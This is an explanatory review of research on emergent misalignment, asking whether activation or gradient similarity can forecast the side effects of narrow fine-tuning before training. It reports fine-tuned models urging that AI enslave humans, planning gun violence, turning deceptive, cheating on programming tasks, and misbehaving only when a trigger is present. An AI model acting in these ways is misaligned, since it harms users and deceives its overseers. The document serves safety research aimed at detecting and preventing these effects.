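# Forecasting the side effects of narrow fine-tuning from activation similarity and gradient similarity

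## What is being forecast and what the two similarities measure

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on a small set of examples, usually to teach it a skill, a style or a subject. In narrow fine-tuning, all the examples show one limited behaviour. The model learns that behaviour, but often other behaviours also change unintentionally. These side effects occur in commercial products too. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a set of business-skill examples in the training data of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 that made the model more dishonest, an effect discovered only after deployment. Two measurements inside the model might warn developers of side effects before training. One is the similarity of the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) across two behaviours, and the other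 is the similarity of the gradients (the changes to its weights that training on each behaviour would make).

### The insecure-code experiment

A result from Jan Betley and colleagues, published as a preprint in February 2025 and in *Nature* in January 2026, made side effects hard to ignore. They fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which a user asks for Python code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without any warning. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Nature Asia's press release for the paper, reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But about 20% of its answers to a set of questions unrelated to programming were also misaligned, meaning harmful or malicious, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. When asked for philosophical thoughts, the fine-tuned model suggested that AI should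 enslave humans. Betley's team called the effect emergent misalignment.

The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes several comparisons that help isolate the cause of the misalignment. A model trained on the same requests paired with secure code showed no misalignment, so programming data alone did not cause it. Nor did a model show misalignment when the users in its training data asked for insecure code for educational purposes, even though the assistant's answers were unchanged. Forecasting from the answers alone would therefore miss the difference in side effects between this dataset and the original. The insecure-code model refused harmful requests much more often than a jailbroken model (one whose refusals someone has broken down), yet did worse on tests of deception and truthfulness. Training on 500 distinct examples had little effect, while training on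 6,000 had a large one. When the training data contained insecure code only alongside a trigger in the user's text, the misalignment also appeared only with the trigger.

The educational data later proved a weaker control than it had seemed. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the same data and found significant misalignment when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts. They also trained GPT-4o on a mix of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat. It gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the ordinary questions, but 25% of the time when a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) told it to answer inside a code template. Whether a side effect appears therefore depends partly on the test, so a forecast has to name the test as well as the behaviour.

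How large is the effect? Smaller than 20%, in most settings. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the well-known figure rests on eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards for their interesting answers; on 48 questions fixed in advance the rate was 6%. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but among 12 open models only two showed it in both of two repeated runs. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, measured about 4.7% in an open coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder. Other replications came out strong. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, trained four large models on the original data and had GPT-4o grade their answers to the eight questions from 0 to 100, with higher meaning better aligned:

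| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

In the middle column, secure code did not affect the two GPT models but lowered Qwen3-235B's score by eleven points, about a third of the drop from insecure code. Fine-tuning tends to shift some traits whatever the training data, and this general shift is called drift. A forecast that a dataset will lower alignment can come true through drift alone, so Schreiber and Goldstein count only the difference between the insecure and secure versions of a model.

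### What happens in a training step

A language model is a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. It reads text in pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, shows it a prompt together with an example answer and measures how badly it would have predicted that answer. The measure is the loss. For an answer of T tokens it is usually

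L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(token t | prompt and earlier tokens),

so a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds little (0.11 before averaging) and one to which it gave 0.5 adds more (0.69).

For every weight one can then ask how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up a touch. The list of all these slopes is the gradient, g. A training step moves each weight a small way against its slope:

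new weights = old weights − η · g,

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If one weight has a slope of 2 and η is 0.01, the weight drops by 0.02 and the loss drops by roughly 0.04. Practical training averages the gradient over a batch of examples, and the usual optimisers rescale it weight by weight, but the principle is the same.

Many experiments on side effects use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. For a weight matrix W, LoRA adds two thin matrices B and A, and the model computes with W + BA, up to a constant factor on BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has nearly 17 million weights, and a LoRA of rank 32 adds about 262,000, or 1.6%. The training runs can also be short. Schreiber and Goldstein trained DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model with 671 billion weights, on 5,400 examples of insecure code for 43 steps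 in batches of 128, computing the loss only on the answers. The trained model completed the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would" with a plan to confront the person with a gun. The same model trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship."

### Activations, gradients and their similarity

A model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one below. After each layer, every token has its own vector of numbers, called its activation. Qwen3-235B, the model Costa and Vicente use, has 94 layers and produces 4,096 numbers per token after each one. The model computes activations whenever it runs, so recording them requires only text, with no training or example answers.

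To compare two vectors, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The numerator is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both vectors have length 5. The cosine is therefore 24/25, or 0.96, so the vectors point in nearly the same direction. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3) the cosine is 0, and for exactly opposite vectors it is −1. Some methods use the dot product without dividing by the lengths, so longer vectors count for more.

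Activation similarity compares the model's activations as it reads or writes two kinds of text, such as insecure code and malicious advice. A high value means that the model represents the two similarly at the chosen layer, according to the chosen measure. Many methods first reduce a trait to a single "trait direction" in activation space, along which the trait rises or falls, and then measure how far the training examples lie along it.

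Gradient similarity applies the same arithmetic to the weight changes. One computes the gradient of the loss on an example of insecure code and on an example of malicious advice, then compares the two to see whether they would change the weights in the same way. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) explain the appeal of this method in *Follow the Gradient*: a gradient describes the update that the model would make by training on the example, whatever the example looks like on the surface. Gradients are harder to obtain than activations. A gradient requires a target answer, because without one there is no loss, and it has as many entries as there are weights to train, so in practice researchers compress it or compute it for only some layers. The influence function, a more elaborate related method, also corrects for the curvature of the loss.

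Activation similarity and gradient similarity are each measured on one model at one point in training. Fine-tuning GPT-4o changes its activations and gradients, so it matters a good deal whether someone measured the similarities before or after.

### Forecast, detection and attribution

A forecast is a prediction made before the fine-tuning run. Detection and attribution both come afterwards. Detection looks for changes in the tuned model, while attribution traces a change that somebody has already noticed back to training examples. Researchers use the word "predict" for all three, so it helps to check what input a method needs.

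MNEME, a tool built by Kassem and colleagues, can detect side effects only once the tuned model exists, although the subtitle of their paper refers to predicting them. It runs about 200 million tokens of general text through both the original and the tuned model and records their activations at one layer. From these it learns a shared dictionary of roughly 100,000 features and estimates whether fine-tuning has amplified or suppressed each one. A language model then describes the features in words. On a Qwen2.5-Coder model trained on insecure code, the amplified features included one for prompts that ask for a toxic or harmful reply. Kassem and colleagues report an accuracy of 68.2% for emergent misalignment in their results table (their introduction gives 50%), against 49.7% for random guessing. MNEME does not need the fine-tuning data, which makes it useful to auditors.

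*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning and found a "toxic persona" feature that separates misaligned models from aligned ones, sometimes before ordinary tests show anything wrong. The feature can give early warning during training, but this is not a forecast because training has already begun. Reddy and colleagues compared insecure code with harmful answers in gradient space, which was attribution because the harmful answers came from models that were already misaligned. They also used the same kind of score as a forecast. They took unsafe answers from an existing collection, found the examples in a large open training set whose gradients aligned most closely with those of the unsafe answers, and removed those examples before training.

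### Four questions a forecast can answer

A developer choosing training data first needs to know which datasets are risky. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of more than 5,000 items for predicting this. Each item names a model, a dataset and a failure mode such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning will increase that failure mode significantly, by more than the model drifts when fine-tuned on harmless data. People are not good at predicting side effects by reading the data. Ye and colleagues showed machine-learning researchers datasets selected or built to have hidden side effects and asked which behaviour each one induced. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time on the same datasets.

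When a dataset is risky, one may want to find the examples responsible, drop them and keep the rest. A method can rank examples well for this purpose without showing whether a dataset as a whole is dangerous, because some examples will rank highest even when all of them are harmless.

A forecast must also cover which other behaviours will change. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately. On average, models fine-tuned on insecure code scored 0.00 on the eight questions of Betley's team, which indicates no misalignment, but their discrimination score rose by 0.18 on a scale where 1 is the worst. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. A correct forecast of "misalignment"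 in general can therefore miss the behaviour that a developer cares about.

The hardest question is how far a behaviour will move and in which direction. For a test behaviour labelled Panda in the model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, *From Data to Behavior* (2026) got the direction right but underestimated the size of the change. It forecast a rate of 23.2% after fine-tuning, and the actual rate was 63.4%. On the same task with a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, the forecast took 449 seconds of computing time, while fine-tuning took 2,519. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) defines "spillover" from trait A to trait B as the change in B, up or down, when one deliberately brings out A. Spillover from B to A is a separate number and may be quite different.

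### How to score a forecast

Four measures are often used to score forecasts, and they assess different things. Suppose fine-tuning raised four traits by 10, 20, 30 and 40 points, and the forecasts were 1, 2, 4 and 3.

Spearman correlation, written ρ, compares only the order of the forecast and actual changes. It is 1 if the orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The forecast here swaps the two largest changes and orders the rest correctly, so ρ = 0.8. Its numbers are all about ten times too small, but this doesn't affect ρ. Hunter and colleagues score their forecasts this way, over all pairs of different traits.

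R² is about size. It is the share of the variation in the outcomes that the forecast accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances of the outcomes from their mean).

If the forecast had been 10, 20, 30 and 30, the squared errors would add up to 100 and the outcomes' squared distances from their average to 500, so R² would be 0.8. The actual forecast of 1, 2, 4 and 3 has an R² of −3.9, far worse than forecasting the average every time. Many studies first fit a straight line from the forecasts to the outcomes, so a forecast isn't penalized for being on the wrong scale. This version of R² is easy to confuse with the one used here. In real data, Domingues and colleagues found that the score on the eight Betley questions explains changes in anti-human sentiment well (R² = 0.79) and changes in deception poorly (0.28).

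AUC, or AUROC, suits yes-or-no outcomes. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. For example, if two risky datasets score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1, three of the four risky-harmless pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average. Chen and colleagues have good reason to prefer AUC to plain accuracy, because only about 22% of their test cases were positive. A forecaster who always answers "no" would be right about 78% of the time without telling any cases apart. Their best method reaches an AUC of 0.801, while leading language models that simply read a sample of the data and answer range from 0.48 to 0.65.

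Filtering and retraining takes the most compute of any test, but it is probably the most convincing way to check which examples are responsible for a side effect. The examples that a method ranks as most responsible are removed, and the model is trained again without them. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to a dataset of bad career advice that made a model misaligned in about 45% of its answers. Removing a random fifth of the data changed almost nothing. Removing the fifth with the highest influence estimates lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest raised it to almost 55%. In a second experiment, half the data was good advice and half was bad. A standard harmfulness classifier separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 against 0.9171 for the influence estimate, but filtering by the influence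 estimate worked at least as well. A high AUC for recognising bad examples is evidently not evidence that a method can identify which of them cause the misalignment.

### The three positions

The argument for activation similarity is that a model's behaviours are linked by shared internal representations, such as the persona feature of Wang and colleagues, so training data will change the traits whose directions its activations already lie along. Reddy and colleagues argue for gradient similarity on the grounds that side effects come from weight updates, so forecasts should compare the updates themselves. The third view, which draws on the results of Hunter and colleagues, is that a small trial forecasts side effects better than either similarity. The trial consists of bringing out the trait with a system prompt, or fine-tuning a different model on it, and seeing what else changes.

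## The case for activation similarity

Wang and colleagues suspect that writing insecure code and suggesting that AI should enslave humans seem unrelated only because people describe them in human terms, and that the model's activations may provide a better description. On their account, a language model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, the first stage of training, on general text. Some of these characters are malicious or sarcastic, and the model represents them as directions in activation space. Fine-tuning on insecure code favours any change that makes insecure code more likely, and moving the activations towards a malicious character is one such change. The model uses the same direction when it answers questions about marriage or money, so those answers change too.

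This account can support a forecast only if the directions exist before fine-tuning starts and cause the side effects. A direction that only accompanies misbehaviour in one dataset might not do so in another.

### Extracting a trait direction

The standard method comes from Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the procedure and adapt it to OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published snapshots from throughout its pretraining. For the trait "evil" it goes as follows:

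1. Write two contrasting instructions, one telling the model to harm and manipulate people and the other telling it to be harmless.
2. Have the model answer questions under each instruction. The protocol combines 20 questions with 5 phrasings of the instruction, which gives 100 answers for the trait. One question asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash, and a typical "evil" answer is to keep the cash and return the wallet empty.
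3. Have a second language model grade each answer from 0 to 100 on whether it shows the intended character and whether it is coherent. Discard the answers that fall short on either.
4. Record the activations at one layer, averaged over the tokens of each remaining answer. Average these over all the "evil" answers and over all the harmless ones, and subtract:

v = (mean activation of "evil" answers) − (mean activation of harmless answers).

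The subtraction cancels most of what the two sets of answers share, such as their subject and language. The difference should mainly reflect the trait, although it also includes any difference in style that goes with the trait.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted working trait directions after only 0.22% of OLMo-3's pretraining. "Evil" reached full strength early, while humour had barely emerged by the end. Directions from early snapshots still worked when added to the activations of the finished chat model, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions. So at least some trait directions are in place long before a developer fine-tunes the model. They can also survive fine-tuning. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that an honesty direction taken from the original Llama-3.3-70B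 still raised honesty after training on risky financial advice had made the model misaligned.

Some directions track their trait much better than others. *Neural Transparency* (2025) tested eight of them on system prompts that expressed a trait at five levels of strength, with five prompts per level. The trait's level explained most of the variance in a prompt's position along the direction for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity (R² of 0.73 to 0.90). The fit was weaker for sycophancy and encouragement (0.56 to 0.57) and weakest for hallucination (0.34). The test involved no fine-tuning, but a direction that tracks hallucination this weakly in prompts seems unlikely to forecast it well from training data.

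For some traits, the standard method produces no usable direction. This can happen if the model will not act out the trait, because the grading step then leaves nothing to average. As a workaround, *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes transferring the direction from a related fine-tuned version of the model.

### The projection difference

To turn a direction into a forecast, Runjin Chen's team compared each training answer with the answer that the model itself would have given to the same prompt. For a dataset of n examples,

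projection difference = (1/n) · Σ v · [a(prompt, training answer) − a(prompt, model's own answer)],

where a is the average activation over the answer at the chosen layer and v is the trait direction, scaled to length 1. Suppose activations had only two entries and v were (0.6, 0.8). A training answer with activation (5, 5) has a projection of 7 and the model's own answer, at (3, 2), has one of 3.4, so the difference is 3.6. Training on this example should push the model towards the trait.

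Now suppose the prompt asks for a villain's speech. The training answer might again project to 7, but the model's own attempt might project to 6.9, because the model can already write villains. The difference is only 0.1, so training on this example would change the model little. One method saves compute by skipping the model's own answers and using only v · a(prompt, training answer). As *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) points out, this method can give a high score to examples that would hardly change the model.

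*Persona Vectors* reports that the projection difference of a dataset, computed before training, correlates with the model's trait score after training. The experiments used two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The training sets included misaligned opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and faulty solutions to school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The mathematics set is a demanding case because a person screening it for malice would find only mathematical errors.

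This kind of correlation helps rank datasets by risk. To convert a projection difference of 3.6 into points on a sycophancy test, a developer would first have to fine-tune on several datasets and fit a line to the results, and that line might not hold for another model or trait.

The projection difference can also rank the examples within a dataset. Kowal and colleagues took four of the *Persona Vectors* datasets, each half harmless and half bad, and scored every example with several methods, including the projection difference. Filtering out the highest-scoring examples and retraining lowered the model's score for "evil" or sycophancy substantially in every setting. Scoring 1,000 examples by projection difference took 142 seconds, against 1,161 for an influence function, and the version without the model's own answers took 57. (Kowal and colleagues also derive the projection difference as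 a rough approximation to a kind of influence function, so the two families of method are related.)

### Amplifying and removing the directions

A correlation would also appear if the direction only indicated bad text and fine-tuning caused the side effects in some other way. A better test is to change the activations directly and see whether the side effects change too.

Wang and colleagues did this in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Theirs had 2.1 million features, learned from GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text. They ran 44 test questions through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then added each of these directions to the original model's activations to see which produced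 misalignment, and narrowed the list to ten.

The strongest feature, "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. In both cases the team kept the intervention weak enough that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, so the effect isn't just incoherent output.

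Many of the other nine features concern sarcasm or satire. Adding a sarcasm feature to GPT-4o produced factual errors, while adding the toxic persona made it recommend more illegal acts without increasing factual errors. The fine-tuned models also differed in which features had become active, and no model's misbehavior quite matched the effects of any single feature. A forecast based on one "misalignment" direction would therefore miss some of the differences between datasets.

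Two results from the same experiments fit the idea that fine-tuning amplifies something the model already has. Reinforcement learning, which gives the model only a score for each answer and no example to copy, also produced emergent misalignment when the score rewarded bad answers. A score carries far less information than 6,000 written examples, so it seems unlikely to have created a malicious character from nothing. The misalignment was also easy to reverse. After training on insecure code, 35 steps of training on secure code removed nearly all of it, and 35 steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, even though that advice is unrelated to code.

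If fine-tuning draws on directions that already exist, different narrow datasets should move a model in similar ways. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) found that models fine-tuned separately on different kinds of bad advice had similar misalignment directions. Intervening on these directions changed the models' behaviour, and a direction found in one model could be used to suppress misalignment in another.

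In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for the parts of the model that contribute to such a direction. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. Adding each model's own misalignment direction at layer 23 made that model more misaligned. For instance, the sports model's misaligned answers rose from 30 to 48 out of 80. They then ranked the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, by how much each contributed to the direction. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three models.

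Next they replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model, and compared this with replacing randomly chosen heads from the same layers:

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | After replacing top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
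| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each. The medical result is clearly weaker than the other two. The example answers used to compute all three directions came from the medical model, which may have made the directions look more alike than they are. Still, replacing the same five heads hardly affected a model trained on good medical advice, so these heads do not seem to carry the effects of fine-tuning in general.

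These studies all used already misaligned models to find their directions, but a forecast needs the direction beforehand. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, extracted it from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning. Nadaf had the model generate an ordinary answer, then ran the model on that answer twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer was the same both times, the difference in activations reflected only the change in the described speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four subject areas, including code and sports, and summarised each area's differences by a subspace of four directions. The subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on a scale where 1 means identical, while random ones would overlap by less than 0.001.

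Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing this subspace from its activations at every step. This reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model, which had not been trained on the bad advice, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers, and the rate rose with the amount added. Blocking the same directions in the weight updates made almost no difference (26.6% against 26.7%). This seems to favour looking at activations, although that run trained fewer parts of the model.

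As a side effect, the removal also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, and its score for the narrow behaviour fell from 0.90 to zero. This would support the activation view if it happened because the narrow and broad behaviours depend on the same directions. But the removal may instead have left the model unable to play any bad character, and Nadaf did not run the test that would distinguish these explanations. The scores for the narrow and broad behaviours also came from the same alignment grades, so the two results are not independent. Removing the subspace after training eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Either the fine-tuned model can by then misbehave in ways that don't depend on the subspace, or removal is less effective at that stage.

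Traits are also less neatly arranged in activation space than the theory might suggest. Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each towards a different trait, and measured how the activations at layer 31 had shifted on 50 neutral prompts. The cosines between all 276 pairs of shifts were positive, ranging from 0.09 to 0.84, even for traits that change behaviour in opposite directions. Drift made up about half the length of each shift. After they removed it, the shifts for supposedly opposite traits were still no more opposed than those for random pairs.

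These were shifts in fine-tuned models, and a direction extracted from contrasting prompts could be cleaner. But the result calls for caution about any claim that two fine-tuned models have moved "the same way". Nadaf, for instance, found that three models trained on different bad advice shared a direction with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random weight changes. Random weight changes don't cause the drift that fine-tuning does, so models trained on harmless text would have been a stricter comparison. Without them, it is difficult to say how much of the 0.90 is due to misalignment.

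### Predicting which questions go wrong

Even a badly misaligned model answers many questions normally. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (June 2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues asked whether a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict which questions it would get wrong afterwards. They used two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, one specialised for code, and fine-tuned them on risky financial advice or insecure code.

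They did not begin with a trait direction. They ran each test question through the model before fine-tuning and recorded its activation at the final layer. An activation in a model of this size has thousands of entries, too many to fit a formula to a few hundred questions, so they compressed it with random projections. They drew 150 random directions and, for question i and direction j, computed

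z(i, j) = (activation of question i · direction j)².

Each question now had 150 numbers. The random directions have no meaning individually, but together they preserve a lot of information about how the questions differ.

The next step was to predict the fine-tuned model's harmlessness score on each question, from 0 to 100, as a weighted sum of these numbers. With 150 inputs, an ordinary regression would partly fit noise. The Lasso, a form of regression with a penalty on large weights, reduces this risk. It chooses the weights b to minimise

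Σᵢ (scoreᵢ − b₀ − Σⱼ bⱼ · z(i, j))² + λ · Σⱼ |bⱼ|.

The penalty, whose strength is λ, pushes many of the weights to exactly zero, so only the useful directions remain. To check the result, the team fitted the weights on some of the questions and predicted the scores of the others. They did this with activations from the original chat model and from the pretrained model behind it, taking either the last token of the question or the average over its tokens. The R² values were:

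| Fine-tuning data and test questions | Chat model, last token | Chat model, average | Pretrained model, last token | Pretrained model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice, 1,414 everyday questions | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Financial advice, 320 harmfulness questions | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Insecure code, 320 harmfulness questions | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

When the team shuffled the scores among the questions, R² fell to about zero or slightly below, so the signal is real. In the best case, the typical error was 16.4 points, compared with 24.1 for predicting the average score every time. In the worst case, it was 20.8 compared with 24.0, a fairly small gain.

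However, this is only partly a forecast, because the activations come from before fine-tuning but the Lasso learns its weights from the fine-tuned model's scores. A developer would have to fine-tune the model and test it on some questions before predicting the rest. The regression may also be detecting something simple, such as whether a question invites a harmful answer. The pretrained model's harmlessness scores had an average correlation of about 0.3 with those of the misaligned models, which suggests that some questions are risky for any model without much safety training. But the team point out that the questions alone can't explain the failures, because different training sets produce different patterns of failures.

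The training data enters in another part of the study. The idea is that fine-tuning teaches the model to respond differently to the training prompts, and that the change spreads to test questions that the model represents in a similar way. To measure this similarity before fine-tuning, the team found the 128 directions along which the activations of the training prompts vary most. They then computed how much of each test question's activation lies within the space of those directions:

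overlap = (length of the part inside the space) / (length of the whole activation),

with the average of the training prompts subtracted first. An overlap of 1 means that the training prompts' main directions fully describe the question, and 0 means that they miss it completely.

After fine-tuning, they measured how the activations of both sets of prompts had shifted, and tried to rebuild each test question's shift from the 128 main directions of the training prompts' shifts. At the last token, the rebuilt shift had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9 with the real one. This worked better for questions that had overlapped more with the training prompts before fine-tuning. At layer 32, in the middle of the network, a curve based on the overlap explained 84% of the variation on average, compared with 3% when random directions replaced the training prompts' directions.

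This is good evidence that activation similarity before training predicts how activations will move. It is weaker evidence about behaviour, because the 84% concerns shifts in activations, not misaligned answers. The result also depends heavily on the choice of measurement, and a developer who picked the wrong layer would conclude that similarity hardly matters. The figure drops to 26% at the final layer, and averaging over all the prompt's tokens lowers the layer-32 figure to 25%.

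### Predicting which subjects suffer

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's skills. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) presents a method that forecasts this damage without any fine-tuning. It is based on the observation that showing a model a few worked examples in its prompt often has similar effects to training on them, so the prompt might reveal which internal features the training would change.

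The first test compared two lists of features in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using LIMO, a set of 817 mathematics problems with worked solutions. One list, made before any fine-tuning, held the 100 sparse autoencoder features that changed most when worked solutions were added to the prompt. The other held the 100 that changed most after the model was fine-tuned on LIMO. The lists shared 57 features, where chance would give about one at most. The overlap was 62 with coding data and 57 with health dialogues. It was much smaller for raw activations because fine-tuning spreads its effects more evenly across them.

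To predict the effect on another subject, the method measures how strongly that subject involves the 100 predicted features. For each question in, say, engineering, it compares the features with and without five worked engineering examples in the prompt:

transfer score = average over questions of Σ (feature with examples − feature without)²,

where the sum runs over the 100 features. A high score means that the subject depends on features that the fine-tuning will probably change, so performance should change more.

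In three models fine-tuned on LIMO, the scores correlated with the size of the change in performance on MMLU-Pro, an exam covering 14 subject areas. The correlation was above 0.75 for all three. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it was 0.77 after training on code and 0.71 after training on health dialogues. A probe trained to predict the changes directly from activations, without first predicting which features would shift, showed no meaningful relationship between activations and changes in performance. Similarity between two subjects' activations was evidently not enough on its own to predict the changes in this test.

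Those correlations probably overstate how well the method predicts side effects. The team calculated them on the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, which they could identify only after fine-tuning, and leaving out the middle of a range usually raises a correlation. The score also predicts the size of a change but not its direction. This mattered little in their experiments because nearly every subject got worse after training on LIMO. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, lost 9.8% in engineering and 0.2% in law. But for traits, the direction often matters most, because a dataset that makes a model much more honest is not a problem.

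Even a forecast of size can be useful. When the researchers added 220 engineering and law examples to the LIMO data, dividing them in proportion to the two subjects' scores kept performance balanced across both. The method did not work for reinforcement learning, where the score had little correlation with the changes in performance because the predictions of which features would shift were poor. The correlation was strong again when the researchers used the features that had actually shifted, but those are known only after training.

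### Traits that nobody thought to name

The projection difference can only measure a trait after someone has thought of it, described it and written contrasting instructions to find its direction. A dataset can therefore score zero for "evil" and sycophancy and still make the model worse in a way that nobody thought to measure.

One answer is to list many traits. In the cases that have surprised developers, the trait was often familiar, such as the dishonesty of Claude Opus 4.7 or the discrimination in models trained on insecure code. Nobody expected its connection with the training data, which is the kind of connection a projection difference is meant to find. Adding traits also takes little compute. The activations of the training answers and of the model's own answers are computed only once, and each new trait then requires about a hundred contrasting answers and one dot product per example.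 The list will still have gaps where the method can't extract a good direction for a trait.

A direction may also respond to more than the trait that led to its discovery. Wang and colleagues examined a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. It scored 0% on their misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature had become more active, and it had become more deceptive on other tests. The feature also became more active when only 5% of a training set was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score began to rise only when bad examples made up 25% of the data for health advice, or 75% for code.

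Sparse autoencoders find features without anyone having to name a trait first. Wang and colleagues ranked 2.1 million GPT-4o features using only the fine-tuning data, without the misalignment questions. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were among the 100 whose activation rose most. Someone reading descriptions of those 100 could have spotted the problem without looking for misalignment.

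But this ranking requires the fine-tuned model, so it detects side effects rather than forecasting them. To forecast them, one could combine the ranking with the approach of Zhang, Wang and colleagues by putting the training examples in the prompt and reading descriptions of the features that shift. That looks like the most promising reply to the objection, although their tests covered exam subjects, not character traits, and about 40 of the 100 features they predicted were wrong.

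Someone would also have to decide which of the 100 features matter. Wang and colleagues did this by amplifying each feature and checking for misalignment, which again requires knowing what to check for. They say they don't know how well an unsupervised version of this step would work. Their case was also easy because the fine-tuning was short, the misbehaviour was blatant and a standard set of questions already existed to elicit it.

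## Why gradient similarity should predict side effects

Side effects come from weight updates, which gradients describe in advance. The training procedure therefore gives a formula that connects gradient similarity to the outcome, whereas activation similarity has no such formula. But the formula holds only for small steps, and it predicts loss rather than behaviour.

### One training step

Let g_A be the gradient of the loss on behaviour A, which a developer is training, and g_B the gradient of the loss on some other behaviour B. A step of size η changes the weights by −η · g_A. Expanding B's loss around the current weights gives

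change in B's loss = −η (g_A · g_B) + ½ η² (g_Aᵀ H_B g_A) + smaller terms.

The first term multiplies each weight's change by the slope of B's loss with respect to that weight, then sums the results. If the dot product of A's and B's gradients is positive, training on A lowers B's loss and makes the example answers for B more likely, which is a warning sign when B is harmful.

Take a model with two weights, η = 0.01 and g_A = (3, 4). The table shows the first-order predictions for three other behaviours:

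| Behaviour | Gradient | Dot product with A | Cosine with A | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | (1, 2) | 11 | 0.98 | −0.11 |
| C | (2, −3) | −6 | −0.33 | +0.06 |
| D | (6, 0) | 18 | 0.60 | −0.18 |

Training on A should bring out B and suppress C. It should bring out D even more than B. D's gradient is less similar in direction to A's than B's is, but it is longer, which means that D's loss responds more strongly to small weight changes. Cosine similarity ignores gradient length, so it ranks B above D. The dot product accounts for length, so it is the natural choice for forecasting which behaviour's loss will change most.

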